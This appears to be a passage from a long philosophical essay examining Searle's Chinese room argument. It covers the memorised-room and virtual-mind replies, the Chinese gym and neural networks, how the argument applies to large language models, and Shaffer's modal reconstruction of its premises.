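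Searle would hardly accept the liver as a counterexample, because he thinks an organ that merely emulates a brain understands nothing. But a small change makes the example harder for him to reject. Suppose surgeons implant in the man a second living brain, taken from a Chinese speaker. His blood keeps it alive, and wires connect it to a keyboard. Searle holds that brains understand because of their biology, and this brain's biology has not changed, so it should still understand Chinese even though the man does not.

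A defender can fairly object that the implanted brain is not part of the man, who is only carrying around what is left of another person. But Searle called the system part of the man because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and everything in the implanted brain is in him too. If being inside the man is enough to make something part of him, the narrower principle is false. If a part must belong to his own mind, the principle may be true, but premise (a) needs a better argument, since memorising the rules shows only that the system is inside him. Each premise looks most secure under a different meaning of "part".

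Another way to protect the narrower principle is to say that only whole people understand anything, but Searle cannot consistently say this. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Margaret Boden, who wrote in 1988 that understanding English is a property of people and not of their brains. If she is right, no part of a person understands any language, and the narrower principle is trivially true. But Copeland cites Searle's reply to Dennett, in which Searle found "nothing at all odd about saying that my brain understands English". He thought denying this was as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't.

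This remark does not refute the narrower principle, since Searle and his brain both understand English. It means only that he cannot defend the principle by claiming that parts of people never understand anything. Boden's view would be of little use to him anyway. If the memorised system failed to understand Chinese because it was part of a person, its failure would not be evidence about a computer on a desk, which is not part of anyone.

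Copeland's cases still differ from the memorised room, because the tissue in the cellar works by itself while its owner looks on, whereas the memorising man deliberately does every step himself and knows that he is doing it. Someone could therefore propose a still narrower principle: if a person does not understand Chinese, nothing that he deliberately works through in his head can produce an understanding of Chinese in anyone. None of the examples above refutes this principle. But a believer in strong AI has no reason to grant it, because he thinks that working through the right program is what produces understanding. The principle therefore assumes most of what Searle set out to prove.

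### The authority of the man's denial

All these versions begin with the premise that the man cannot understand Chinese, and the evidence for it is that he would tell us so. This relies on what Copeland calls Searle's Incorrigibility Thesis, the assumption that if the man sincerely says he does not understand the symbols, then he does not understand them and nobody else can correct him. Copeland complains that Searle gives no argument for this either.

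The assumption is hard to combine with the Part-Of principle. A defender of the principle could say that the man in the cellar can now prove theorems of tense logic, because a part of him does, and that he is mistaken when he denies it. Copeland answers that if this man's denial can be dismissed, so can the memorising man's. Searle can therefore keep the principle only by giving up his evidence that the memorising man does not understand Chinese.

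Damper doubts that the memorising man's lack of understanding is as clear as Searle thinks. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He takes the idea from Robert Abelson, one of the 1980 commentators, who asked when a person stops merely manipulating rules and starts really understanding. If a child can progress from rules to understanding through practice, a man who has exchanged Chinese messages for years might too.

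The comparison is weaker than it looks, and Damper admits a difference in kind. A teacher helps the child see what the tables are for, and the child can lay out four rows of three buttons and count them. The man never learns what any of his symbols stands for, because the rules he has memorised connect shapes only with other shapes. If he worked out from context that a certain symbol means "salt", he would be starting to learn Chinese, but he would be doing more than the program requires. It is better to grant Searle that the man does not understand Chinese, at least in the ordinary sense of "understand".

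Harnad gives the best account of why the man's denial should count for so much. Normally nobody can check from the inside whether another being has a mind. But according to the theory that Searle attacks, a mental state is just a computational state, whatever physical thing is in it. A person who puts himself into the same computational state as the machine should therefore be able to tell whether the mental state is there. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". The man who memorises the room can make this check, and he finds no understanding of Chinese.

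A critic can reply that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad says that Searle has no real defence against this reply, because the whole argument depends on understanding being a conscious state that a person can truthfully report. But Harnad thinks Searle needs none. People do sometimes know things unconsciously, as when someone cannot recall a phone number but his fingers can still dial it. Harnad thinks such episodes had better be brief. Exchanging letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime without being able to read any of them would be more like sleepwalking or speaking in tongues, and is not what anyone means by understanding a language.

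This claim about what the word "understanding" means seems fair. If it is correct, the man's denial is very good evidence that he himself does not understand. But his denial can rule out understanding in the whole system only if any conscious understanding there would have to be his. Harnad himself says that the argument would not work against a machine that was only partly computational, because the man could not then be the entire system. Harnad's defence therefore depends on the man being the entire system in the purely computational case.

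### A second mind in the same head

Harnad says that after memorising the rules, Searle "would be all there was to the system". This is a stronger claim than Searle's own, which is that the system is part of him. If Harnad's claim meant that the man and the system were identical, the argument would not need the Part-Of principle, because whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any name. For example, if Mark Twain could not read Chinese, then Samuel Clemens could not either.

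But the man and the system are not the same. The man existed before he learned the rules and would still exist if he forgot them, while the system would not. He also understands English, and nobody says that the Chinese system does. At most he contains the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Cole (1984) and Ned Block (1998) both deny that memorising the rules turns the man into the system. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with two people in one head. The one who spoke only English could be unaware of what the Chinese replies meant, while the one who spoke only Chinese understood them.

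Dennett had suggested something similar in 1980. In a passage that Damper quotes, Dennett says that there may be two people in one body, or that the English speaker may have been "engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese. On the second picture, premise (a) reverses the relation, since the man would be a part of the Chinese speaker. Damper finds it not entirely clear which of several objections Dennett regards as decisive.

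Other philosophers give what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the virtual mind reply, that a running program may create a new mind identical neither with the man nor with the whole system. Marvin Minsky suggested this when Searle's article first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. A familiar comparison is a video game character, who may be brave or stupid although the console is neither. Defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to the system, whereas defenders of the virtual mind reply hold that strong AI should claim only that running the right program creates understanding, whoever or whatever has it.

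Several writers have used this idea against the memorised room. John Haugeland objected in 2002 that Searle asks what it would be like for him to carry out, consciously and in his own mind, the operations supposed to produce *another* mind. If they did, Haugeland sees no reason why the person carrying them out should share that mind's understanding. Chalmers compared the man to a demon who merely keeps the causal process going. In 1996 he wrote that the room might contain "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", with one organisation responsible for the Chinese speaker's experiences and a quite different one for the demon's.

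Tim Maudlin reached a similar conclusion in 1989. His article describes Olympia, an imaginary machine that carries out the steps of a Turing machine by moving water between buckets, and mainly attacks the claim that such a machine could be conscious. Maudlin nevertheless wrote that Searle "has done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist at the same time. As with Copeland's logical reply, a philosopher can make this point without believing that the second mind exists.

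Searle had already considered a version of the idea in 1980. Some critics said that the memorising man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle replied that they are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and that the questions are about a restaurant, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, because it consists of the man following rules written in English.

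Searle judges what the Chinese subsystem knows by asking what the man knows about his work. But the man looks at the shapes and remembers the rules, so the knowledge that one squiggle follows another is his. A second mind, if there were one, might know nothing about squiggles, just as English speakers know nothing about the firing of their own neurons. Searle's method settles the matter only if the subsystem cannot know anything that the man does not, which is the narrower Part-Of principle again. The fact that the rules are in English does not help his argument either. A man who had memorised Turing's chess program in English would produce chess moves, but English grammar would not explain why they were good.

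Searle also thinks his critics' reasoning would apply to the stomach. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it processes information and runs any number of programs. The critic may answer that nobody can hold a conversation with a stomach. Searle responds that this difference depends only on the observer, because people could treat what goes into and out of his digestive organs as information if they liked.

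This is a serious objection to anyone who claims that the system understands just because it gives the right answers. The comparison with stomachs is less convincing. A reader who knows Chinese can see that the man's replies to new questions make sense. To read a stomach's products as sensible replies, someone would have to invent a new code for each one, and would then be supplying the conversation himself. Even if the comparison worked, the objection would not apply to someone who claims only that Searle has not ruled out a second mind.

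### One program, two languages

Cole developed the virtual mind reply in papers of 1991 and 1994. He had already argued that the answers to questions about height or breakfast would not be the man's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further example of his, in which one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages show different knowledge, memories, beliefs and desires. The program answers no when asked in Chinese whether it knows any Korean, and also when asked in Korean whether it knows any Chinese.

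Suppose the Chinese answers come from someone who claims to have grown up in Harbin and to hate the sea, while the Korean answers come from someone who claims to have spent thirty years on a fishing boat and to have loved it. One man, with the whole program in his head, works out both sets of answers. He has never been to either country and doesn't know that he is discussing the sea.

Cole argues that if there were minds behind these answers, one would understand Chinese but not Korean, and the other Korean but not Chinese. Nothing can both understand Korean and not understand it, so they would be two different minds. The man understands neither language, so he is not identical with either of them. The system as a whole cannot be identical with both, because a single thing cannot be two different minds. It might in principle be identical with one of them, but there is no reason to pick the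 Chinese speaker over the Korean speaker. Cole concludes that minds and persons are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

The argument works only if the answers are sincere. A novelist can write letters from a Chinese farmer and a Korean fisherman who contradict each other on every point, but only one mind is writing them. A defender of Searle will go further and deny, as before, that the people described exist at all, since nobody thinks a video game with a stupid character contains a stupid mind.

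The example supports Cole's earlier conclusion that anyone who understood the Chinese would be somebody other than the man. It does not show that the program creates even one mind, but Cole does not need it to. If Cole's conclusion is right, Searle's test of asking the man cannot settle whether anyone understands the Chinese, because the man would say that he understood none whether or not the program had created someone who did.

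### Replies from Harnad and Penrose

Harnad counts second minds among the "heroics" and calls them ad hoc, meaning that people make them up only to save a theory from a counterexample.

The charge that the second mind is ad hoc is not quite fair, although a second mind does sound incredible. The theory Harnad is attacking holds that running the right program is enough for a mind, whatever runs it. Someone who already believed this would expect a mind to appear when a man ran the program in his head, with the memories and opinions that the program gave it, not the man's. Once the man reports that he understands nothing, the theory predicts a second mind. That prediction may be a good reason to reject the theory, but the reason would be that it is hard to believe, whereas Searle's argument was supposed to show that the theory is inconsistent with a plain fact about the man.

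Harnad has a better argument. Believers in strong AI hold that the hardware does not matter, so they cannot dismiss the man as the wrong kind of hardware without giving up their theory. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to make an exception for the man. But supporters of the virtual mind reply make no exception, because they think the hardware *never* does the understanding. On their view, an electronic computer running the program would no more understand Chinese than the man does, and in both cases any understanding would belong to the mind that the running program had created.

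The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose attacked the virtual mind reply in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he expands the room to the size of India and has India's inhabitants do the processing. He finds it very implausible that a person carrying out the steps would produce a "disembodied" understanding "whose presence does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". Penrose also argues separately, from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, that computation cannot account for consciousness. Chalmers and others have disputed that argument.

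The understanding would not quite be "disembodied", since it would depend on a very large number of Indians just as a person's understanding depends on neurons. The rest of Penrose's complaint is that the idea seems unlikely. Many people will share his reaction, but Cole's example of the conscious neurons, who could not believe that their activity produced an English speaker, is a reason not to trust that reaction too far. More importantly, supporters of the virtual mind reply expect the people doing the processing to be unaware of the new mind.

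According to the same encyclopedia entry, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. No program of that time could have passed for a native speaker in an unrestricted Chinese conversation, let alone one simple enough for people to work through themselves. A negative result could therefore count against the idea that a person who carries out some modest program creates a second mind, but it could not show what would happen with the program in Searle's story. No experiment on actual people could show that such a second mind is impossible.

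### What the reductio leaves out

The first premise of the short *reductio* in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that if strong AI is true, any system running a certain program C comes to understand Chinese. The second is that "I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese".

The premises contradict strong AI only if "I" and "the system that runs C" are the same thing. In the original room this was doubtful, because the man could do nothing without his books. The memorised room improves on this, because the man now has no equipment and it is natural to say that he runs the program. If he does, and if the doctrine is that *whatever runs C itself understands Chinese*, then one man who runs C and understands no Chinese refutes it. This argument needs no Part-Of principle, since it doesn't depend on any conclusion about a part of him.

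A believer in strong AI can avoid the contradiction by changing the first premise to say that whenever something runs C, this creates an understanding of Chinese in someone or something, though not necessarily in the thing that runs it. The second premise is still true, but it no longer contradicts the first. To restore the contradiction, Searle would need the stronger second premise that he could run C without *anyone or anything* coming to understand Chinese as a result. The man's report supports only the weaker premise, because he could sincerely make the same report even if a second mind in his head understood Chinese.

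Searle might complain that his opponents have changed the subject, since his definition of strong AI requires the computer itself to understand. This is a fair complaint against anyone who defended the original wording and then quietly dropped it. But the new wording keeps the main claim, that the right program is sufficient for understanding, and changes only who does the understanding. Searle's conclusion covers this version too, since he says in his abstract that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". To establish this, he has to rule out understanding anywhere, not only in the man.

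Searle gives a reason that would cover every case when he writes that the subsystems "are no better off than the man was in the first place", since they too have only symbols and rules. This repeats his general principle about syntax and semantics, and if that principle is true, the argument doesn't need the man to memorise anything.

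## From one program to every computer and to neural networks

Suppose the man's failure to understand Chinese did show that the whole system fails to understand it. That would show that running the program in the room doesn't guarantee understanding, but Searle's conclusion is about every program that anyone could write. Strong AI needs only one program that guarantees understanding. To refute it, Searle has to show that, for every possible program, some system could run it without understanding. The system can be different for each program.

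### When one case can stand for all

Mathematicians often prove something about all numbers of some kind by reasoning about one of them. For example, if a number is even, it is twice some whole number, so its square is four times a whole number and therefore divisible by four. This proof covers every even number because it uses only the fact that the number is even. A proof that the square of 6 is divisible by nine does not extend to 8, because it depends on 6 being a multiple of three.

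Searle generalises in the first way, and Copeland accepts this part of the argument. The story mentions no specific features of the program, so Copeland thinks that if the argument worked at all, it would work for every AI program there will ever be.

But an argument can rely on a feature without mentioning it. Someone who draws a triangle to represent all triangles may draw one with two equal sides, and then conclude something from the drawing that is true only of such triangles. Readers of Searle's story might similarly be relying on a picture of a very simple rule book.

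### What the rule book has to contain

Searle's story makes the rule book sound like a tourist's phrase book. In the sample rule he gives in 1990, the man takes a certain sign from one basket and puts it next to a sign from another. Schank's program was limited too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole points out that it could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, all in the third person. But Searle wants his conclusion to hold for a program that could keep up any conversation.

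Such a program cannot be just a list of answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues for this from arithmetic. A Chinese speaker can ask what four times thirty-seven is, or ask the same about any other numbers. No finite book can list all the answers, so a finite book that copes with every such question must contain procedures for working out answers that nobody wrote down. (Any actual conversation comes to an end, so an unimaginably long list could still get through a single test. The argument applies to a book that could handle whichever question came next.)

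Searle can accept this, since he never claimed that the book was a list. However elaborate the procedures are, each step identifies the symbols by their shapes, and the man can carry it out without learning what they mean. This argument depends only on the rules being formal, so it applies to every program.

The claim that the system doesn't understand Chinese is harder to generalise than the claim that the man doesn't. A reader may be sure that a man and a phrase book don't together understand Chinese, but less sure about a man whose books and notes contain rules for arithmetic, keep track of the conversation and change in response to it. To rule out understanding in the second case, Searle has to return to his principle that syntax is not enough for semantics. The generalisation is therefore sound for the man's ignorance, but it doesn't help Searle infer from that ignorance that the system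 doesn't understand.

### Can the man run every program?

Searle's argument also assumes that the man can run every program. In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, Sprevak (2007) argues that this assumption is false. He thinks Searle bases it on the Church–Turing thesis, a basic claim about what computers can do, and that the thesis does not support it.

A function pairs inputs with outputs. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) attribute to Alonzo Church the thesis that if a rote procedure can find a function's outputs in finite time, then a finite set of operations, applied repeatedly, can do so too. They also report that Turing showed that one very simple kind of machine can compute all such functions, given the right program, enough memory and enough time. A man with rules, paper and patience can do whatever that machine does. So if some computable function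 describes how a Chinese speaker answers questions, the man can compute it.

But the Churchlands also note that machines running different programs can compute the same function. One person might find 4 × 37 by adding 37 four times, and another by multiplying 30 and 7 by 4 and adding the results. So the thesis guarantees that the man can produce the right answers by some program, but not that he can run the one a believer in strong AI has in mind. If understanding depends on how the answers are produced, and the man can produce them only in another way, his failure to understand is not a counterexample. More time and paper would not help, because they do not turn one program into another.

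This objection is unusual because Sprevak does not suggest that anything in the room understands Chinese. He concludes only that someone can accept what Searle says about the room and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. Searle's own wording allows for this. In 1990, he described programs as able to run in any sort of substance, "provided only that the substance is able to carry the program". Sprevak disputes that a man with pencil and paper can carry every program.

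An obvious reply is that the man could imitate whatever machine the program needs. Laptops can play old console games using an emulator, a program that reproduces the workings of the console, and we naturally say that the laptop is running the game. But on this account, the man follows the emulator's rules, and the original program runs on the machine he imitates. Someone could then suggest that the imitated machine understands Chinese although the man doesn't, which is very close to the systems reply and the virtual mind reply.

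Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, argues that Sprevak must either give up part of his objection or accept one of the familiar replies to Searle, which would make his objection depend on someone else's. That would make it less original, but Searle would still have to defend his premise that a person can run any program. The Church–Turing thesis supports only the claim that a person can compute any computable function.

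### Networks of simple units

In the 1980s many researchers turned from writing rules to training artificial neural networks, also called connectionist systems. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. In Copeland's example, one unit receives signals from three others through connections with weights of 1, 2 and 3. If all three are on, its total input is 6. If the second connection has a weight of −2 instead, the total is 2. The unit switches on when its total input reaches a threshold.

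Nobody has to write rules that tell such a network how to do its task. To teach one to reverse a pattern of ons and offs, a trainer might pick 50 patterns at random, compare the network's output for each with the right answer, and adjust the weights to bring the two closer. The trainer may go through the set several hundred times. If the patterns are varied enough, the network can then reverse patterns that were not in the set.

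Copeland thinks most networks of this kind do not manipulate symbols. They turn one list of numbers into another. An engineer can build a network that handles symbols, but few researchers were doing so. This matters because Searle's argument was about symbols and rules. The Churchlands agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese, but they expected more from machines built like brains. Searle answered in 1990 with two arguments meant to cover networks as well.

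### The Chinese gym

For the first argument, Searle replaces the room with a gym full of English speakers, each of whom does the work of a unit or a connection. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players pass each other plastic tokens, green for connections that excite a unit and red for connections that inhibit it, and the number of tokens represents the weight. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, and changes the list when the trainer shouts instructions. Searle says that nobody in the gym speaks a word of Chinese, and that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means, although it could give correct answers to Chinese questions.

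A similar idea appeared long before in "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking. But the students did translate the sentence, even though none of them knew they were translating.

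Copeland divides the gym argument into two inferences:

1. No individual player can understand Chinese.
2. So the simulation as a whole cannot understand Chinese.
3. So the network that the players simulate cannot understand Chinese.

The move from 1 to 2 is the step from part to whole that he rejects in the original room, and he finds it even worse here. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, defends Searle by arguing that the man's mental properties are what matters, against what he calls a "virtual consensus" that they are irrelevant. Even if Restrepo is right about the room, where one man does all the computing, each player in the gym does only a tiny share of the work and is in a poor position to report on the whole.

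Many people who reject the first inference will still feel sure that a gym full of people swapping tokens does not understand Chinese. Copeland expects this and argues that, even if they are right, a further step is needed to conclude that the network does not understand Chinese either.

### The storm that leaves nobody wet

Searle has often warned against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. A computer simulation of a storm will not leave anyone wet, and a simulation of burning petrol will not drive a car. He is rejecting arguments of this form:

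- S simulates X.
- X can do a certain thing.
- So S can do it.

The second inference in the gym argument has this form:

- S simulates X.
- S cannot do a certain thing.
- So X cannot do it.

Copeland points out that the two forms are either both valid or both invalid. A counterexample to either form is a case where S simulates X and X can do something that S cannot. Logicians call each form a contrapositive of the other, meaning that swapping the conclusion with one of the premises and negating both turns one form into the other.

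Even if the gym understands nothing, the network it simulates might understand Chinese, as Searle's own examples show. A simulated storm cannot make anyone wet, and Searle remarks that if ping-pong balls replaced the water molecules in a pool, anyone who jumped in would stay dry. By the second form of argument, it would follow that real storms and real water cannot make anyone wet either.

Searle's second argument from 1990 does not use the gym. A serial machine can compute anything that a parallel machine can, one step at a time. The man in the original room is therefore computationally equivalent to a network, and if he does not understand Chinese just by doing the computations, neither does the network. Copeland lays out the simulations involved: given unlimited resources, a conventional computer can simulate any network, and the man can simulate the computer, so he can simulate the network.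 But to conclude that the network does not understand Chinese, Searle again has to infer that the whole simulation does not understand it because the man does not, and then that the network does not because the simulation does not.

The original room does not have this extra problem. As Copeland notes, the man and his books are already a machine that manipulates symbols, so they do not simulate one. The problem arises when Searle extends the argument to devices that may not work with symbols.

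### What Searle could reply

Searle could point to the word "solely", since he claims only that no network could understand Chinese solely by computing. His opponents also cannot rely on the example of the storm. A computer can simulate a storm without producing rain because rain is not a computation. But if understanding *is* a computation, anything that carries out the same computation must understand too. So if the gym carries out the same computation as the network and understands nothing, the network does not understand solely by computing.

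Copeland accepts that the inference is valid if the simulation of a computational device is exact enough, since an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. But he denies that the gym could be an exact simulation. A network that could converse in Chinese might have as many as a thousand million million connections. Even if everyone alive today joined in, each person would have to handle more than a hundred thousand of them. A supporter of the gym may object that this is only a thought experiment. Copeland replies that a world where people could do all this would be so different from ours that he has no firm intuitions about it.

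This complaint is slightly surprising, coming from the person who invented the man in the cellar, whose brain tissue proves theorems for his kidnappers. But the cellar example only has to be a consistent story in which a part can do something the whole person cannot. The gym example works only if people are persuaded that there is no understanding anywhere in the gym, and their confidence probably comes from picturing a hall with a few hundred people.

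The reply closes the gap between the gym and the network, provided that the two perform the same computation. Searle still needs the step from the players to the gym, which Copeland also rejects. The reply also limits what Searle can conclude. Copeland observes that if either of the 1990 arguments worked as written, it would show that the networks in question cannot think at all, which is a stronger conclusion than the falsity of strong AI. With "solely" in place, that stronger conclusion no longer follows.

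It is also debatable what makes two computations the same. If giving the same answers is enough, the man and the network perform the same computation. If the steps must also match, they may not, and the defence faces Sprevak's objection.

### Large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether these models understand what they read and write.

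The original room is a closer comparison for language models than the gym. A language model is software, made up of a very large table of learned weights and the arithmetic for using them. A man who did that arithmetic on paper would be running the same program as the computer, not simulating some other device. A model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word, which would take him more than six thousand years at one per second. But a man could in principle run this program, so the objection about simulated storms has little force here, and neither does Sprevak's. It remains to be shown that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either.

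*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies Searle's reasoning to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers process and produce sequences of symbols according to learned statistical rules, and the paper argues that there is no evidence they comprehend those symbols. It raises a modified version of this worry about models that also take in images or sound. The paper is right that learned rules can be as formal as written ones, so a model is not exempt from Searle's argument just because nobody wrote its rules. But a lack of evidence is only a reason to doubt that present models comprehend, and new evidence could change that. Searle claimed much more, since his argument was supposed to settle the question for every program in advance.

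*Agentic Large Language Models* presents Bender and Koller's 2020 octopus test as an application of Searle's reasoning. Two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus listening in learns the patterns well enough to try answering in place of one of them. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. Their argument avoids the step from part to whole because the octopus is the whole learner. But their conclusion is narrower than Searle's, which covers every program, whatever its training.

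Other writers think the argument no longer fits modern AI systems. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that how language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines Searle's argument", though it adds that this alone does not prove his conclusion false. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, is more cautious. He thinks the room persuades people because they picture a fixed book that somebody wrote, full of unrelated symbols, and a man who cannot tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. Modern systems differ from this picture. One small network, trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, learned a method that was neither in its training data nor built into its design. Another, trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal pattern that mirrors the eight-by-eight board, which it had never seen.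 Kim also cites evidence that some language models' reports about their internal states depend causally on those states.

Kim argues that the formal structure of Searle's argument may survive, but that its picture of how AI works must now be defended separately. He does not claim that these systems understand, and he notes that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. His challenge to Searle's picture is a good point about why people find the story convincing, but it does less damage to the deduction, because Searle's premises require the rules to be formal and do not require anyone to have written them. A man who worked through the Othello network's arithmetic would still see only numbers, and might never guess that they had anything to do with a board. But his ignorance does not settle whether the network's internal pattern amounts to any understanding of the game, because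 that is a question about the whole system.

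## Shaffer's charge that a premise claims too much

Searle argues from the man's ignorance of Chinese to a conclusion about every program. This requires two inferences, from the man to the whole system and from one program to all others. Shaffer reconstructs the argument so that a single premise covers both. He thinks this premise is false and that the debate has suffered because neither side stated it explicitly.

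### The argument in nine lines

Searle presents his argument as a story, which Shaffer finds unfortunate because it is hard to tell whether a story is sound. His own version has nine lines:

1. The man knows no Chinese.
2. He knows English.
3. He receives sets of Chinese strings.
4. He has formal instructions in English that pair some sets of strings with others.
5. He has formal instructions in English for handing out a particular string in response to another.
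6. His handling of the strings is indistinguishable, as behaviour, from that of a fluent Chinese speaker.
7. If 1 to 6 are jointly possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
8. 1 to 6 are jointly possible.
9. Therefore, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Mental content is what a thought is about, which Searle's axioms call semantics. Statements are jointly possible if they could all be true together.

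Lines 1 to 6 describe the room, and lines 7 to 9 contain all the reasoning. They have the same form as "If the shop is open we can buy bread, and it is open, so we can buy bread." Anyone who accepts 7 and 8 has to accept 9, so the argument is valid. The "logical hole" in Shaffer's title refers to premise 7, which he thinks is false.

He thinks nobody can object to any of the first six lines individually, because Searle stipulates them. He compares them to the Barber paradox, a story about a barber who shaves all the men in his village who do not shave themselves, and no others. If the barber shaves himself, he does not, and if he does not, he does, so no such barber could exist, even though each part of the story is unobjectionable on its own. This comparison helps a critic, because stipulating lines 1 to 6 likewise does not guarantee that they are jointly possible, so premise 8 is still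 open to challenge.

Shaffer finds two versions of the systems reply that fit his numbered lines. One rejects premise 8, on the grounds that anyone who did everything in lines 2 to 6 would in some sense know Chinese, which contradicts line 1. The other accepts premise 8 but rejects premise 7, holding that the room understands Chinese even if the man does not. An anonymous referee suggested this second version and considered it more common. Shaffer says both beg the question because they assume that handling symbols as a Chinese speaker does is enough for understanding, which Searle denies. Shaffer wanted a way to reject premise 7 that assumes less.

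### Splitting premise 7

Shaffer first asks whether Searle could make do with a weaker premise, which he calls 7':

- 7'. If 1 to 6 are jointly possible, then the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker.

This is hard to dispute, since the man in the story knows no Chinese. But it supports only a conclusion about him, and line 9 is about syntax in general. To reach line 9, Searle needs a bridging premise, which Shaffer labels SM, for "Searle's mistake":

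- SM. If the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer says that 7' and SM together are equivalent to 7, but the entailment holds in only one direction. The pair entails 7, because the two conditionals form a chain. But 7 does not entail the pair, because a conditional can be true even if a chain that would entail it contains a false conditional. For example, "if it rains tonight, tomorrow's match is off" may be true because rain will close the only road to the ground, while "if it rains tonight, the pitch will flood" is false because the pitch drains well.

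The slip could have mattered, because Shaffer wants to show that 7 is false by showing that SM is false. The entailment from the pair to 7 is not enough for this, because it allows 7 to be true even if SM is false. In the same way, a match can be cancelled even if the pitch does not flood.

Given premise 8, which Shaffer accepts, a counterexample to SM also refutes premise 7, without relying on the equivalence. Suppose SM is false. Then the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, but syntax is sufficient for mental content. By premise 8, lines 1 to 6 are jointly possible. So the "if" part of premise 7 is true and the "then" part is false, which makes premise 7 false.

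Shaffer also makes the more cautious charge that SM is "unproved and highly questionable". If both sides accept 7' and 8, the charge also applies to premise 7. In that case, 7 and SM are either both true or both false, so a reason to doubt one is a reason to doubt the other.

### A world where meaning emerges

Shaffer reads SM as the claim that it is impossible for the man in the story to fail to understand Chinese while syntax is sufficient for semantics. A single possible world in which both were true would refute SM.

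He also restates premise 7 as the claim that there is no possible world where 1 to 6 are true and the man has a Chinese speaker's mental states. This version hardly claims too much, since by line 1 the man knows no Chinese. But Shaffer adds in a footnote that the same point applies to the room. If the premise means that there is no possible world where 1 to 6 are true and *the room* understands Chinese, it is a very strong claim. Nute and Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, both reply that the premise claims much less than Shaffer thinks, because of what "not sufficient" means.

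Shaffer's counterexample is a world, w1, that is like ours except that its laws of nature allow one additional emergent property (a property that a whole has but its parts lack). In w1, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The man in the room follows his rules without understanding Chinese, but he would understand it if his syntax were rich enough. In w1, then, the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states even though enough syntax is sufficient for meaning.

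The Churchlands' "luminous room", which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, makes a similar point without an invented law. Someone waves a magnet about, sees no light, and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell's theory is wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is mistaken because waving a magnet by hand produces waves whose frequency is far too low to see. A process that fails to produce an effect on a small scale or at a low speed may still produce it when it is larger or faster.

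Shaffer thinks his example avoids begging the question because it does not require him to say that the room or the man understands anything. A defender of strong AI need only say that syntax *could* be sufficient for semantics. This is a weaker claim, but Searle rejects it too. He calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and logical truths hold in every possible world, including w1 if there is such a world. So Shaffer still needs a reason to think w1 is possible, and Feng objects that he assumes this without showing it. Shaffer's reasons are that emergent meaning involves no contradiction and that the actual world contains many emergent properties, such as liquidity.

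### Is meaning like liquidity?

A glass of water is liquid, although no single molecule in it is. Physicists can explain this by how the molecules attract and slide past one another, without a special law for when liquidity appears. Shaffer's w1 needs such a law, and he does not suggest how symbols might give rise to meaning without one. The comparison with water therefore shows only that wholes can have properties their parts lack. Searle accepted this when he told the Churchlands that mental features might emerge in a big enough gym, though not through computation.

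Searle doubts that anything could emerge from syntax in particular. In 1990, he argued that symbols and programs are abstract, with no essential physical properties and so no causal powers. He warned against thinking of syntax as a physical phenomenon with undiscovered powers, like electromagnetic radiation or hydrogen atoms. Liquidity depends on what water molecules are like, whereas a program's syntax is the same whether it runs on silicon or beer cans.

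Shaffer answers in a footnote that syntax is just structure, and that structures are as real as anything else. This seems right but incomplete. An arch stays up because of how its blocks are arranged, but the same arrangement that works in brick or granite fails in wet sponge. The arrangement has its effect only through the material. Searle could say the same about computers and conclude that any meaning would come from the structure and the material together. Shaffer would have to reply that the law in w1 applies to the structure whatever it is made of. Such a law is strange but not contradictory, and a counterexample only needs to be consistent.

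The footnote also says that Searle's only real reason for accepting SM is that syntax is not really there, because people impose it on systems when they interpret them. Searle did come to believe this. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. But he presents this as a separate argument, which he says he should have seen ten years earlier. In the Chinese room argument, he had assumed that a computer could be described by its syntax without any problem.

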